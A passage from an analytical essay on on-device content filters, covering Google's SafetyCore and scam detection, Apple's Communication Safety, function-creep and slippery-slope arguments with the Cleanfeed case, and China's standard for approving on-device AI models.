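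Pieter Arntz was not reassured, and wrote in Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) that he uses end-to-end encryption so that only he and the recipient see his messages, and that Google was now looking at his pictures. He also wrote that SafetyCore had permission to do almost anything on the device. GrapheneOS is the better source on that point, because its developers regularly read the compiled code of Google's apps, while Arntz's phone had not yet received the update. Arntz doubted the promise not to collect pictures because an AI model needs training and a phone is too weak to do it. But Google can train a classifier on other pictures and send the finished model to phones, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

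The complaint about consent is harder to answer. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Android System SafetyCore*, a page on a consumer-protection wiki, objects that Google installed the software without telling people or asking permission. It also warns that Google or an attacker could make SafetyCore look for more than nudity, or check files outside the messaging app. The wiki's editors have marked the article as incomplete and based mostly on speculation. The warning about misuse is speculative, but the lack of notice is documented. Owners who had never heard of SafetyCore had little control over it, even if the feature it supported was off.

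GrapheneOS regretted that Google had not opened SafetyCore's code or models, and refused to include it in its system for that reason, though Google keeps a transparency log of SafetyCore's releases. GrapheneOS also said that SafetyCore is "not usable" for reporting illegal content. This is correct for the software it examined, but an update could change that, as with any filter.

### Arguments for and against inspection without a report

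If a filter's results stay on the phone, no person learns anything from the check. Checking content on company servers is often much worse for privacy. Abelson and colleagues described how thousands of human moderators inspect what the models on those servers flag and help train the models. GrapheneOS similarly compared local filtering with most apps that classify content, which upload it to do so.

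The comparison with a server is less persuasive for end-to-end encrypted messages, which might not be checked at all without a filter on the phone.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, argued that screening itself frustrates people's intention to communicate privately and interferes with their ability to do so. Its *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) defines client-side scanning as the monitoring of content on a user's device "by someone or something other than the user". This definition covers scanners whether they send results to the user, to others or to both. However, the Internet Society was writing about Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, and assumed that scanning would happen without consent and lead to reports to the authorities. Its objections to secret databases and fake alerts have little force against a warning that an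 adult has turned on.

Some critics also worry that people will censor themselves. Someone who knows that a phone checks every picture may decide not to photograph a rash for a doctor, even if the phone would never report it. This is plausible, but the critics of SafetyCore did not measure it. Google claims, citing its own research and a survey of test users, that its scam alerts made people more cautious on the phone, as warnings are supposed to do. This is weak evidence of self-censorship, because becoming wary of a stranger who asks for gift cards is different from giving up an innocent conversation.

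A better way to separate helpful filters from intrusive ones may be to ask whom they serve. In *Important Note*, the security engineer Muffett sorted the features of encrypted messaging apps by colour. Green features, such as a spelling checker, directly serve the user. Amber features serve the company running the service, for instance by helping it prevent fraud, and users who dislike them can go elsewhere. Red features compromise the privacy of the conversation or serve an outside party such as the state, often in the name of protecting children or national security. Muffett thought nudity warnings for teenagers in Meta's Messenger were fine, but he wrote that an amber feature turns red if the law makes it compulsory, even though the code may be the same.

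### Four senses of privacy and four filters

The people in this dispute use "privacy" in at least four senses:

- Secrecy means that nobody else learns what a person's messages and pictures contain, or even a single fact about them, such as whether a picture shows nudity.
- Control over data means that people decide which software may process their messages and pictures, and for what purpose.
- Freedom from inspection means that nobody examines their content on someone else's instructions, whether by eye or by machine.
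- Freedom from interference means that they can write, photograph and send what they like without anyone stopping or steering them.

GrapheneOS mainly defended SafetyCore's record on secrecy. Arntz objected to inspection, and the consumer wiki objected to a loss of control. All three could be right. The table applies each of these senses of privacy to four kinds of filter, from the owner's point of view.

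| Filter | Secrecy | Control over data | Freedom from inspection | Freedom from interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the owner chose | Kept | Kept, if the owner understands the filter and can turn it off | Waived by the owner | Mostly kept, because the owner can dismiss the warning |
| Block that is on by default | Kept, unless someone else notices the block | Reduced | Lost | Lost for anything the filter blocks |
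| Block that alerts a parent | Lost to the parent | Reduced | Lost | Lost for anything the filter blocks |
| Silent report | Lost to whoever receives the report | Lost | Lost | Kept until people suspect that the phone reports them |

An adult who turns on Google's warnings gives up little except the choice of what counts as nudity. The sender has not agreed to anything, but recipients have always been free to examine what others send them.

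Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reported that Britain would legislate for a default block on nude images on children's phones. The makers of the encrypted messaging app Signal called the plan "mass surveillance", according to the headline of TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026). Jack Coulson, head of advocacy at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, used similar language about a proposal to blur images, describing the technology as "experimental AI spyware" in the group's *BBC – Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026).

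Both phrases suggest that somebody is watching, but nobody is if the block sends nothing off the phone. In that case, "surveillance" is accurate only in the sense that a machine inspects the pictures on the state's instructions. The block still interferes with the user, because it stops them from seeing or sending something under a rule that neither they nor their parents wrote. A compulsory block could therefore be red under Muffett's scheme even if it reveals no pictures.

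An alert to a parent removes some secrecy even if the picture never leaves the child's phone. Apple's 2021 plan for Messages included such alerts for children under 13. Google has given parents less information. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* describes no alert to parents about particular pictures. It explains that parents control the setting and the child cannot turn it off, but the child can still open or send a picture after the warning. The child also receives a notification if a parent changes the setting. Many families would want both the warning and the alert for a seven-year-old. A sixteen-year-old has more to lose from an alert, especially if the parent is violent or disapproves of the teenager's relationship.

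A silent report interferes least when someone sends a picture, because the picture goes through as usual. It is the worst of the four for secrecy and control. A government that replaced reporting with a required block would protect secrecy much better, but it would also stop people from doing things that reporting had allowed.

### The 2024 dispute over scam calls

A filter that only warns a device's owner is relatively harmless, but it would become one of the most intrusive kinds if it also reported what it found to someone else. Privacy experts argued about how seriously to take this possibility after Google announced on 14 May 2024 that it was testing a way to detect scams during phone calls. Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone, would analyse the conversation and warn the owner if it followed a pattern common in scams.

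Two days later, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi published *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) in response to experts who had criticised the feature in the press. By his account, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik welcomed protection from scams but warned that someone could repurpose the technology for social surveillance. Michael Veale, a technology law academic, saw a risk of function creep and of abuse by regulators and legislators. The EU was already considering laws that could require client-side scanning. The cryptographer Matthew Green imagined a future in which services would accept people's data only with a cryptographic proof attached. Such a proof could show that the data had passed a check without revealing it.

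Kobeissi had lobbied against Apple's 2021 plan, but he thought these critics had misunderstood what was wrong with it. He objected to its built-in reporting, not the local scanning. Apple's Mail app had filtered spam for decades, and its Photos app recognised faces, places and pets. He saw Google's feature as a more sophisticated version of the same thing. He called the worries of Olejnik and Veale "somewhat reasonable", but he wanted evidence that Google or anyone else planned to repurpose the model.

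*More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post to the Privacy Forum mailing list, took the opposite view, arguing that governments and courts could order Google to listen for other things, such as the word "abortion", and notify the authorities. Muffett accepted the feature on condition that no logs, records or cues left the phone. He also thought calling it client-side scanning was a tactical mistake, because supporters of compulsory scanning could then argue that phones already scan everything and might as well report what they find to the police.

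Kobeissi was right about the feature that Google described. A model that discards the audio it processes preserves secrecy, and his examples show that local analysis is familiar and often welcome. But his demand for evidence of Google's plans partly missed Veale's point. Veale was worried about legislators, and a law could override whatever Google intended. The spam filter shows that the capability is old, so one more filter may add little risk, but a law could target any of these filters in the same way.

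Google kept most of the limits when it launched the feature. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, Scam Detection for calls is off by default, never runs on calls with the owner's contacts, and does not store or send any audio or transcript. The phone beeps at the start of the call and during it to tell everyone the feature is on. The callers have not agreed to the analysis, but the beep gives them a chance to hang up.

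The version for text messages is on by default, but only for conversations with people outside the owner's contacts. The filter doesn't report suspected scams itself, but its warning gives the owner the option to do so. If the owner reports one, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages.

Google's later announcement, *Staying One Step Ahead*, describes the same rules for calls. By then the feature worked on Pixel phones in twelve countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. A few years without a change support Kobeissi's reading of the product so far, but they don't help much in predicting what a future government might demand.

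### What can leak without a report

Muffett's test for an acceptable filter is whether it leaks "even one bit of data" to outsiders. A single bit can reveal a lot. Suppose that 2 per cent of the pictures someone sends contain nudity, and that a filter flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. If an outsider learns only that the filter flagged a certain picture, the probability that it contains nudity rises from 2 per cent to

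(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 66 per cent.

The outsider would have learned something intimate, and would still be wrong about one flagged picture in three.

The app that requests a check is the most obvious route for such a leak. SafetyCore has to give its result to the app, which could then upload it. Google's assurance that the result does not reach Google's servers does not bind another company's app. Google Messages was the first app to use SafetyCore, but others may follow. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* that a test version of Android 17 contained code to connect SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, the system window in which people select pictures to share with an app. Apps could then request a nudity check on the selected pictures. Google had not released the feature, and the code did not show exactly how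 it would work.

An app that already has a picture could classify or upload it without SafetyCore, so SafetyCore's result would usually add little. The result would matter more if the app received it for a picture that the user decided not to share after seeing the warning. Google could avoid this by showing the warning inside the Photo Picker and giving the app nothing unless the user still chooses to share the picture.

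A filter could also reveal information to the sender. A blur that only the recipient sees reveals nothing, but if a phone refused a picture outright and the sender's app showed a failed delivery, the sender could guess that a filter had acted. Google's filter is on by default for teenagers and off for adults, so a refusal would also suggest that the recipient was under 18. An adult looking for children to groom could send test pictures to find out. A filter that blocks pictures should therefore make a blocked picture look to the sender like any other delivered message.

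Crash reports could also expose private information. When a program crashes, a phone may send the program's developer a record of what it was doing, and a careless record could include the name of the app that requested the check, the time of the check or part of the content in memory. Google's promise about "identifiable data" leaves open whether SafetyCore sends other diagnostic data, and Google's help page does not mention crash reports. This omission is not evidence of a leak, but Google could resolve the uncertainty by stating what a SafetyCore crash report contains.

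The age check may reveal more about people than the filter does. People must sign in to a Google Account to use the warnings in Google Messages, and Google sets different defaults for supervised children, other teenagers and adults. Teenagers and adults change the setting in their account, so Google can presumably see who has turned the warnings on. SafetyCore could analyse a picture without any information about whose phone it was on, but the age rules require the account. A law that requires a block only for children also creates a need to establish the user's age on every phone it covers. If the block stays on until the user proves they are an adult, adults may have to show identification or submit to a facial age estimate even if they never see a blocked picture.

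## Function creep

Even a filter that reports to nobody can turn into something its users never agreed to, which critics call function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, wrote that hundreds of publications use the term every year but that none had focused on the concept itself. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in a data-processing system's proper job. That is, each change looks like a little more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different job before people have properly debated whether it should. The term is pejorative because the people who use it are usually calling for that debate.

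Two kinds of change fall outside the definition. If Apple retrains its nudity classifier to stop flagging beach photographs, the filter performs its existing function better. If a parliament debates whether phones should also block pictures of weapons and votes for it, the filter gains a new function, but the decision is made openly and opponents have a chance to fight it. The same change would be function creep if a phone maker quietly added it in a routine update. Many real changes fall in between, because a company can announce a change in a press release that few of its customers read.

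A filter can grow in four directions:

- **More categories**, as when a nudity filter starts to catch violence.
- **More people**, as when a filter for young children covers teenagers and then adults.
- **More apps or devices**, as when a filter in one messaging app moves into video calls and photo albums.
- **Harsher actions**, from a warning to a blur, a block and finally a report.

The claim that a filter "will expand" is too vague to test unless it specifies how, because a filter can expand in one way while staying the same or shrinking in another.

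### The premises of the argument

Abelson and colleagues put the argument in one sentence: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They expected courts to order phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners to sue for blocks of their own after that. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The machinery does not care what it detects.
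- Changing its target is cheap.
- Someone with power will want the change.
- No promise or law will stop it.

The claim that the machinery can be reused for other content is mostly true of the software around the detector. The code that intercepts a picture, the screen that hides it and the update channel would all work for any category. Abelson and colleagues extended the claim to the detector, which they treated as a black box that takes in content and gives out a verdict. But a classifier trained on nudity cannot recognise a banned flag, and a company could choose such a classifier because it is hard to redirect. This objection is much weaker if the detector is a model that takes a written policy as input.

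The work needed to add a new target also depends on the detector, as the flag example showed. A new category also brings false alarms, complaints and bad publicity, which may deter a company even if the update is tiny.

It is hard to deny that someone will want to extend a filter to new purposes. Abelson and colleagues noted that the EU's interest in scanning had already extended from child abuse to terrorism and organised crime. The better reply is that this demand exists with or without a filter on the phone. Companies have scanned uploads on their own servers for years, and France and Germany have long required them to take down Nazi material. A government that can force a phone maker to redirect a filter may also be able to force it to build one. On this view, the risk is old, and adding one more filter does not determine whether it materialises.

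Levy and Robinson responded to the premise about promises and laws with their audited common list of abuse images, which they thought would make mission creep "relatively simple to fix". The list would help guard against secret additions, but it would not stop a legislature from openly adding a category.

As a universal claim, the last premise is false, since laws and promises sometimes hold. Critics do not need it in that form. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person may find appealing, materially increases the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. If A is installing the filter and B is an unwelcome extension, the quantity in dispute is

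P(B | A) − P(B | not A).

Evidence that officials want B helps to show that B is likely if the filter is built. The reply about powerful governments is that B is nearly as likely without the filter. Both can be true, in which case the filter makes little difference. It should matter most where a government or a court could not get a company to build a filter from nothing but could get it to adjust an existing one.

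### A mechanism for each step

Volokh, a law professor, thought that "slippery slope" was a metaphor and that anyone using it should explain how A would lead to B. A could lead to B even if the two are easy to tell apart, because other voters, judges and legislators may not draw the line in the same place.

One way A can lead to B is by making B cheaper. Volokh imagines a proposal for police cameras on street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want cameras only if the police wipe the tapes quickly and do not use face recognition, and 60 per cent would like the full system, with stored tapes and face recognition. Suppose 30 per cent of each of the two groups in favour think cameras cost too much. The full system would then get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while the limited system would get 56 per cent (14 + 42) and pass. Once the cameras are up, the objection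 about cost disappears, and an upgrade to the full system wins with 60 per cent. The people who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the outcome they most opposed, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

In a phone filter, the interception code and the age check are the equivalent of the cameras. Once a company has paid for them, it can add another category for only the cost of changing the detector.

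Other mechanisms could explain other kinds of expansion. Volokh describes an "enforcement need" slope, in which people who were lukewarm about a rule come to support stricter enforcement because they dislike seeing it flouted. If children tap past a warning, pressure grows to block the content instead. If they lie about their age or switch to an app without a filter, pressure grows to cover more people and more apps. An equality slope begins when a halfway position looks unfair or arbitrary. For example, a parent might reasonably ask why a phone hides a nude image but displays a beheading.

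Attitudes can also shift. Volokh writes that in 2001, when Congress debated tracking people's internet use without a warrant, most people on both sides assumed that similar tracking of dialled phone numbers was proper, because a court had allowed it 22 years earlier. People who grow up with a filter on every phone may come to see it as equally natural. Volokh also describes slippery slopes in which each step is too small for busy people to oppose.

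Most of these mechanisms will not operate in any given case. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible. A first policy can also be safer to accept if a constitutional right rules out the feared later one, or if the government deliberately buys equipment that is unsuitable for it.

### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 case

The internet provider BT built Cleanfeed with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, to block web pages showing such material. Cleanfeed ran in BT's network rather than on personal devices, but it raised the same question of who could add to the list of blocked pages. Horten (2011) wrote in *20th Century Fox v BT* that BT intended Cleanfeed only for child abuse sites.

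Six Hollywood studios wanted BT to use Cleanfeed against Newzbin2, a members-only site that indexed pirated films. They had already won a case against the site's predecessor, but Newzbin2's operators were unknown and appeared to be outside Britain. The studios therefore used section 97A of Britain's copyright act, which lets a court issue orders against a provider whose customers infringe copyright. According to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), BT could comply with their draft order by using Cleanfeed.

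On 28 July 2011, Mr Justice Arnold agreed to order BT to block access to Newzbin. He described the order as "narrow and targeted" and said its cost to BT would be "modest and proportionate" (MarkJ, *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites*, 2011). BT had always said that adapting Cleanfeed would not be simple (BBC, *BT given 14 days to block access to Newzbin*). But it later estimated the cost at about £5,000 initially and £100 for each further notification (ISPreview, *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block*, 2011).

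CaseMine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc* summarises the terms the judge settled in October, when he gave BT 14 days to comply. The studios could send BT further addresses without returning to court, as long as the sole or predominant purpose of each was to give access to Newzbin2. BT had built Cleanfeed to protect children, and it asked for permission to shut the system down temporarily for operational reasons. The judge refused, so BT now needed the studios' consent or the court's permission to suspend it.

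The case fits all four premises fairly well. Cleanfeed could block a piracy site as easily as an abuse site, the change was cheap, the law favored the studios, and BT's original purpose for the system had no legal force. The case also fits Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, because the judge considered the modest cost when deciding that the order was proportionate.

The studios might still have won without Cleanfeed. Section 97A had been available since 2003 and did not require a provider to have a filter already, so the judge might have ordered BT to install one, at greater expense. Cleanfeed surely made the order easier to grant, but it is unclear from the case how much easier.

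The extension was also too public to meet Koops's definition, which requires function creep to be imperceptible. The parties argued it in open court, the judge explained it in more than 200 paragraphs, and BT chose not to appeal. BT called the ruling "helpful" because it established that copyright owners must persuade a judge before a provider has to block a site. The studios' later notices to BT were less visible, but they could cover only routes to the same site. Newzbin2 is therefore better evidence for a slippery slope in Volokh's sense than for function creep in Koops's.

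Extending a filter to a new category can also give more people a reason to break it, and if they succeed, it may stop working for the old category too. Before a court ordered BT to block links to Newzbin2, the site's operators threatened to break BT's filters, according to the BBC's *BT ordered to block links to Newzbin 2 website*. BT replied that it would be appalled by any attempt to sabotage a system that protected the innocent.

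Court-ordered blocking began with a film piracy site in 2011 and reached counterfeit goods within a few years. vLex's *Dramatico Entertainment Ltd and Others v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd and Others* records that another judge made a similar order against the provider Sky in December 2011, which Sky did not oppose. In late 2014, makers of luxury goods asked for blocks on sites selling counterfeits. They won their orders even though Section 97A, as 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* explains, does not cover trade marks.

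In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a trade-mark owner must ordinarily repay an innocent internet provider the cost of blocking a site. BT had paid for the Newzbin2 block itself. Jackson, writing for ISPreview, quoted the argument that if providers had to pay, there would be more and more blocks "for relatively trivial reasons". The ruling did not forbid blocking any category of site, but it made new blocks more expensive for trade-mark owners, the reverse of Volokh's cost-lowering slope.

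### Communication Safety from iOS 15.2 to iOS 27

Apple's Communication Safety, the nudity filter for children's accounts, is a closer test because it runs on the device and no court ordered its expansion. In August 2021, more than 90 organisations asked Apple to drop the planned alerts to parents and the photo matching. They argued that the adult in charge of a family's accounts might be abusive, and that gay and transgender children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. Apple removed the alerts before launch. *Explaining Communication Safety* (Rijo, 2026) recounts this change and most of the steps below.

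| Date | Change | Direction of growth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (iOS 15.2) | Apple launches the filter in the United States, for still pictures in Messages. Parents must turn it on, and a child can view the picture after the warnings. | Starting point |
| 2022 | Apple adds Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. | More people |
| September 2023 (iOS 17) | The filter goes worldwide and is on by default for under-13s. It now covers video, AirDrop, FaceTime video messages and the photo picker in some other companies' apps. Adults get a separate, optional warning. | More people; more apps |
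| 2024 (iOS 18) | A child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to view a flagged picture, if the parent has set one. | Harsher action |
| October 2024 (iOS 18.2 test version) | Children in Australia can report a flagged picture to Apple. | Optional reporting |
| September 2025 (iOS 26) | The filter is on by default for ages 13 to 17, and covers live FaceTime calls and shared albums. | More people; more apps |
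| March 2026 (iOS 26.4) | In Britain, the filter is also on for adults who have not confirmed their age. | More people |
| September 2026 (iOS 27) | The filter also catches gore and violence. | More categories |

The filter became the default for all under-18s with iOS 26, a year before iOS 27. In June, Apple (2026) described this default as already in place. Parents can still switch the filter off.

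The filter expanded mostly to more people and apps. Apple took almost five years to add a second category, although it could have shipped a new classifier with any update. Many of the early steps also did not change the filter's purpose, which Apple's Erik Neuenschwander described in 2023 as breaking the chain of coercion that makes children susceptible to abuse. An abuser can send a nude video over AirDrop as easily as a photograph in Messages, so covering both served the same purpose.

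Two of the 2026 changes fit that purpose less well. A violent video may upset a child, but it is not usually part of an attempt to coerce the child into sending nudes. A parent can reasonably want it hidden, but hiding it is a new function for the filter. Apple announced this change in half a sentence of a long press release about parental controls. The announcement was public, so the change was not imperceptible, but it is the sort of small change that Volokh expected busy people to let pass.

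The British change brought adults under a filter that Apple had designed for children. Adults who do not want it must confirm their age, for instance with a credit card or an ID scan, unless Apple already holds suitable evidence such as a payment method. Apple seems to have included adults to make the filter enforceable, since under-18s could easily escape it if people were allowed to leave their age unconfirmed. Apple did this without a legal order. As Thurrott's *iOS 26.4 Introduces Age Verification Requirements for UK Users* points out, the Online Safety Act does not cover iOS, although Ofcom, the British communications regulator, praised the change. Constantin (2026), in *Apple previews its biggest parental controls update in years*, observed that the June announcement came weeks before regulatory deadlines in Britain and the United States. The timing suggests but does not prove that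 officials influenced Apple without having to compel it, since Apple also has commercial reasons to please parents.

The passcode rule partly restored the role that parents lost when Apple dropped the alerts. A child under 13 can still decline to view a flagged picture without a parent finding out, but now has to ask a parent before viewing one.

Reporting grew the least. Apple's current help page, *About Communication Safety on your child's Apple device*, states that Apple receives neither the pictures nor any indication that the filter detected something. Apple's developer licence forbids other companies' apps from sending the filter's nudity result off the device. Apple does receive the picture if a child chooses to report someone. In the Australian version, the report also included the messages just before and after the picture and the contact details of both accounts. Apple may then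 act against the sender's account or pass the report to the police. In June 2026, Apple said it would extend its reporting tools worldwide. The filter now has a reporting channel that it lacked in 2021, but reporting is not automatic because the child must choose to do it.

That separation has held so far, and Apple's record gives some reason to think it may last. MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023) noted that Apple abandoned its photo-matching plan while it was extending Communication Safety. Public opposition stopped the system that would have reported people and led Apple to drop the alerts to parents, but Apple kept expanding the filter that only warned users and blurred images.

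### What would count against the argument

Both histories suggest that a filter which only blocks can expand to more categories, people and apps without becoming a tool for reporting. It may even expand more easily than one that reports, because nobody has to review the matches or send them to the police. Each extension therefore takes less work to run, and privacy groups have less to campaign against. But people notice blocks. Someone whose phone refuses to display a harmless picture knows that something has happened, even if they cannot find the rule behind it, whereas a silent report could go unnoticed for years. This makes a blocking filter harder to expand in secret, and the more likely danger is a series of public steps that each seem too small to oppose.

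Cleanfeed and Communication Safety don't show that every filter will expand in every way. They are also poor evidence of how often filters expand, because they are known for having done so, while a filter that has done the same job for fifteen years attracts no court cases and few articles.

The argument would be weaker if a group of filters had kept to their original categories for a decade, even though they were easy to change and officials or companies wanted them changed. Refusals that held under pressure would also weaken it, as would laws that narrowed a filter. The EU's narrowing of its own scanning proposal is a partial example of such a law. Apple has kept to a single category for five years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a trained classifier is hard to extend. The next five years will be a better test if Apple moves to models that follow written rules.

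The most useful evidence would show how likely the extension was without the filter, which is the second term in Volokh's comparison. If courts ordered blocks just as readily against providers that had no filtering system, then Cleanfeed did little to bring about the Newzbin2 order. If courts refused because building a system would cost too much, that would support the critics' view that an existing filter leads to further blocking by lowering its cost. A similar comparison for phones would examine whether governments demand new categories more often, or get them more easily, from companies that already ship a filter than from those that do not.

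## China: approval of on-device AI as a condition of sale

A government can get its own hazard categories into a phone's filter by refusing to approve any AI model that lacks them. China does this for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). A company must register such a product with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it in the country. Techlicious explained this requirement when the regulator approved Apple's product in July 2026.

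The condition applies to the AI, not the phone. Apple kept selling iPhones in China for two years without Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, while customers elsewhere could use it.

### The national standard

The detailed requirements are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025, following a technical document of February 2024 and a draft of May 2024, so older descriptions of the rules may not match it. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters meant it to support registration and testing, and a company that ignored it would put its approval at risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation,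 thought it unclear how far China could enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. The listed drafters include Baidu, Oppo and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei, but not Apple.

The standard names 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Some of the first eight, such as terrorism and pornography, would be on an American company's list too. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The last of the eight covers any other content that laws or regulations prohibit, so a new law can add a category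 without anyone amending the standard.

To show that a model avoids these risks, the company prepares a keyword library and three sets of test questions.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly | None |
| General test questions | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | Monthly | At least 90% of outputs contain none of the risks |
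| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the "core values" and discrimination risks | Monthly | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups | Monthly | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The government sets the risk categories and the minimum numbers, and the company writes the keywords and questions. The minimums for individual risks account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 required keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the company decides how to use the other 7,500. A cautious company could fill them with anything that officials might object to. But the model is also tested on questions it should answer, so it would fail if it refused every question about Chinese history. It has to discuss the subject acceptably, and a list of forbidden words cannot teach it how.

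### The 2,000 questions and the 95 per cent

In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that chatbots had to refuse at least 95 per cent of prompts designed to elicit subversion or discrimination, and that the regulations called for testing with 2,000 questions. Both statements fit the standard, but they describe separate tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quoted the passage but wrongly stated that Apple's AI must refuse 95 per cent of the 2,000 questions. iPhone in Canada's *Apple AI Must Pass 2,000 Question Test in China* (2025) repeated the mistake.

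Under the standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the general bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's outputs must be acceptable, or 900 out of 1,000. Both refusals and harmless answers count as acceptable. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from the bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them, or 285 out of 300. It may refuse no more than 15 out of 300 questions from the bank it should answer. The 90 per cent requirement is in the main text of the standard, but the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

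An earlier *Wall Street Journal* article, from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave much larger numbers. Citing people familiar with the process, it estimated that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. The current standard sets lower minimums, though companies may still prepare that many.

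*China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* which found that Chinese models were more likely than foreign models to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. The approval process is a plausible cause, but models trained on China's censored internet might show some of the same behaviour without it.

### Extra rules for models on a device

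The standard has a separate section for models that run on a person's own device. The company must activate the service through official channels when someone first uses it. The device must contain a "security module" that checks what the model generates, using keyword libraries or similar technology. The company must be able to push new security policies to the device whenever it is online, and must regularly update the keywords. It must also send repeated reminders to people who have gone a long time without installing a major model update.

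Under these rules, a phone maker can easily add a target. A banned separatist flag, for example, would already fall under the risk of inciting separatism, so the company could add the movement's name and slogans as keywords in the next weekly update without asking anyone to approve a new category. Keywords would not catch a picture of the flag, however.

The module must also keep safety logs, and the device must be able either to upload them or to export them locally. SafetyCore, by contrast, has no reporting function of its own. A company could comply with local export alone, and then nothing would leave the phone automatically. But the phone would still hold a record of what the filter had caught, which police could look for if they seized it. The standard does not specify who may receive the logs. Its general rules also require companies to suspend or otherwise restrict users who repeatedly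 enter illegal or "unhealthy" content.

### Apple, Alibaba and Qwen

Apple could not offer ChatGPT in China as it did elsewhere, because China bans it. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen the Chinese company as a partner. Bloomberg then reported more details. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*, Alibaba was building an on-device system that would analyse and modify Apple's models and filter content as the government directed, without the user knowing. heise's *Apple Intelligence in China* noted that Apple had not commented.

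In June 2025, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence could be about to launch in China* added, citing unnamed sources, that the government could request changes to the models through Alibaba. None of these three articles includes another claim made about the plan, that the phone would disable Apple Intelligence until it had replaced an outdated model. The standard requires reminders rather than a shutdown.

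On 15 July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had registered seven on-device AI services for smartphones. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that these included Apple Intelligence and services from Huawei and Oppo, and that Apple Intelligence would include Alibaba's Qwen model. A month later, three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had also trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support (*Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). If they were right, Apple may have trained some of the required refusals into the model itself, leaving less for a separate filter to block.

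Apple needed a further clearance before it could launch. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a MacRumors article republished by ChinaTechNews, reported in October that the industry ministry had granted permits to put Alibaba's models on iPhones. It also reported that Apple must get government approval for later updates to the models. If so, the government would keep power over the product after its initial approval.

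On 31 October, Apple and Alibaba announced that developers could test the features from 4 November and that the public would get them in December with iOS 27.3. As of 2 December, the features had not yet been released to the public, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no finished product to check for the reported Alibaba layer.

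China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) describes the announced Qwen feature as an optional chatbot that people can use through Siri, the writing tools or the camera. The phone asks permission before it sends Qwen a question, document or picture. The feature is therefore not a compulsory filter, which would also have to check Apple's own features, such as email summaries and suggested replies, for people who never turn Qwen on.

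The best evidence of such a filter comes from the fifth test version of iOS 27, released in August. TechNode reported that text in its code referred to a required "security mechanism" from a local company. The table compares this with the standard and with the 2025 reports.

| | National standard | iOS 27 test code | Unnamed sources in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the filter | Not specified | A local company, not named | Alibaba |
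| Effect on the model's output | The filter reviews it | Not described | The filter censors or alters it |
| Changes to the rules | Regular updates when the device is online | Automatic downloads | The government can request them through Alibaba |
| Information leaving the phone | Logs that the phone can upload or export | No user requests go to Apple or the local company; Apple collects anonymous data and shares it in aggregate | Not described |

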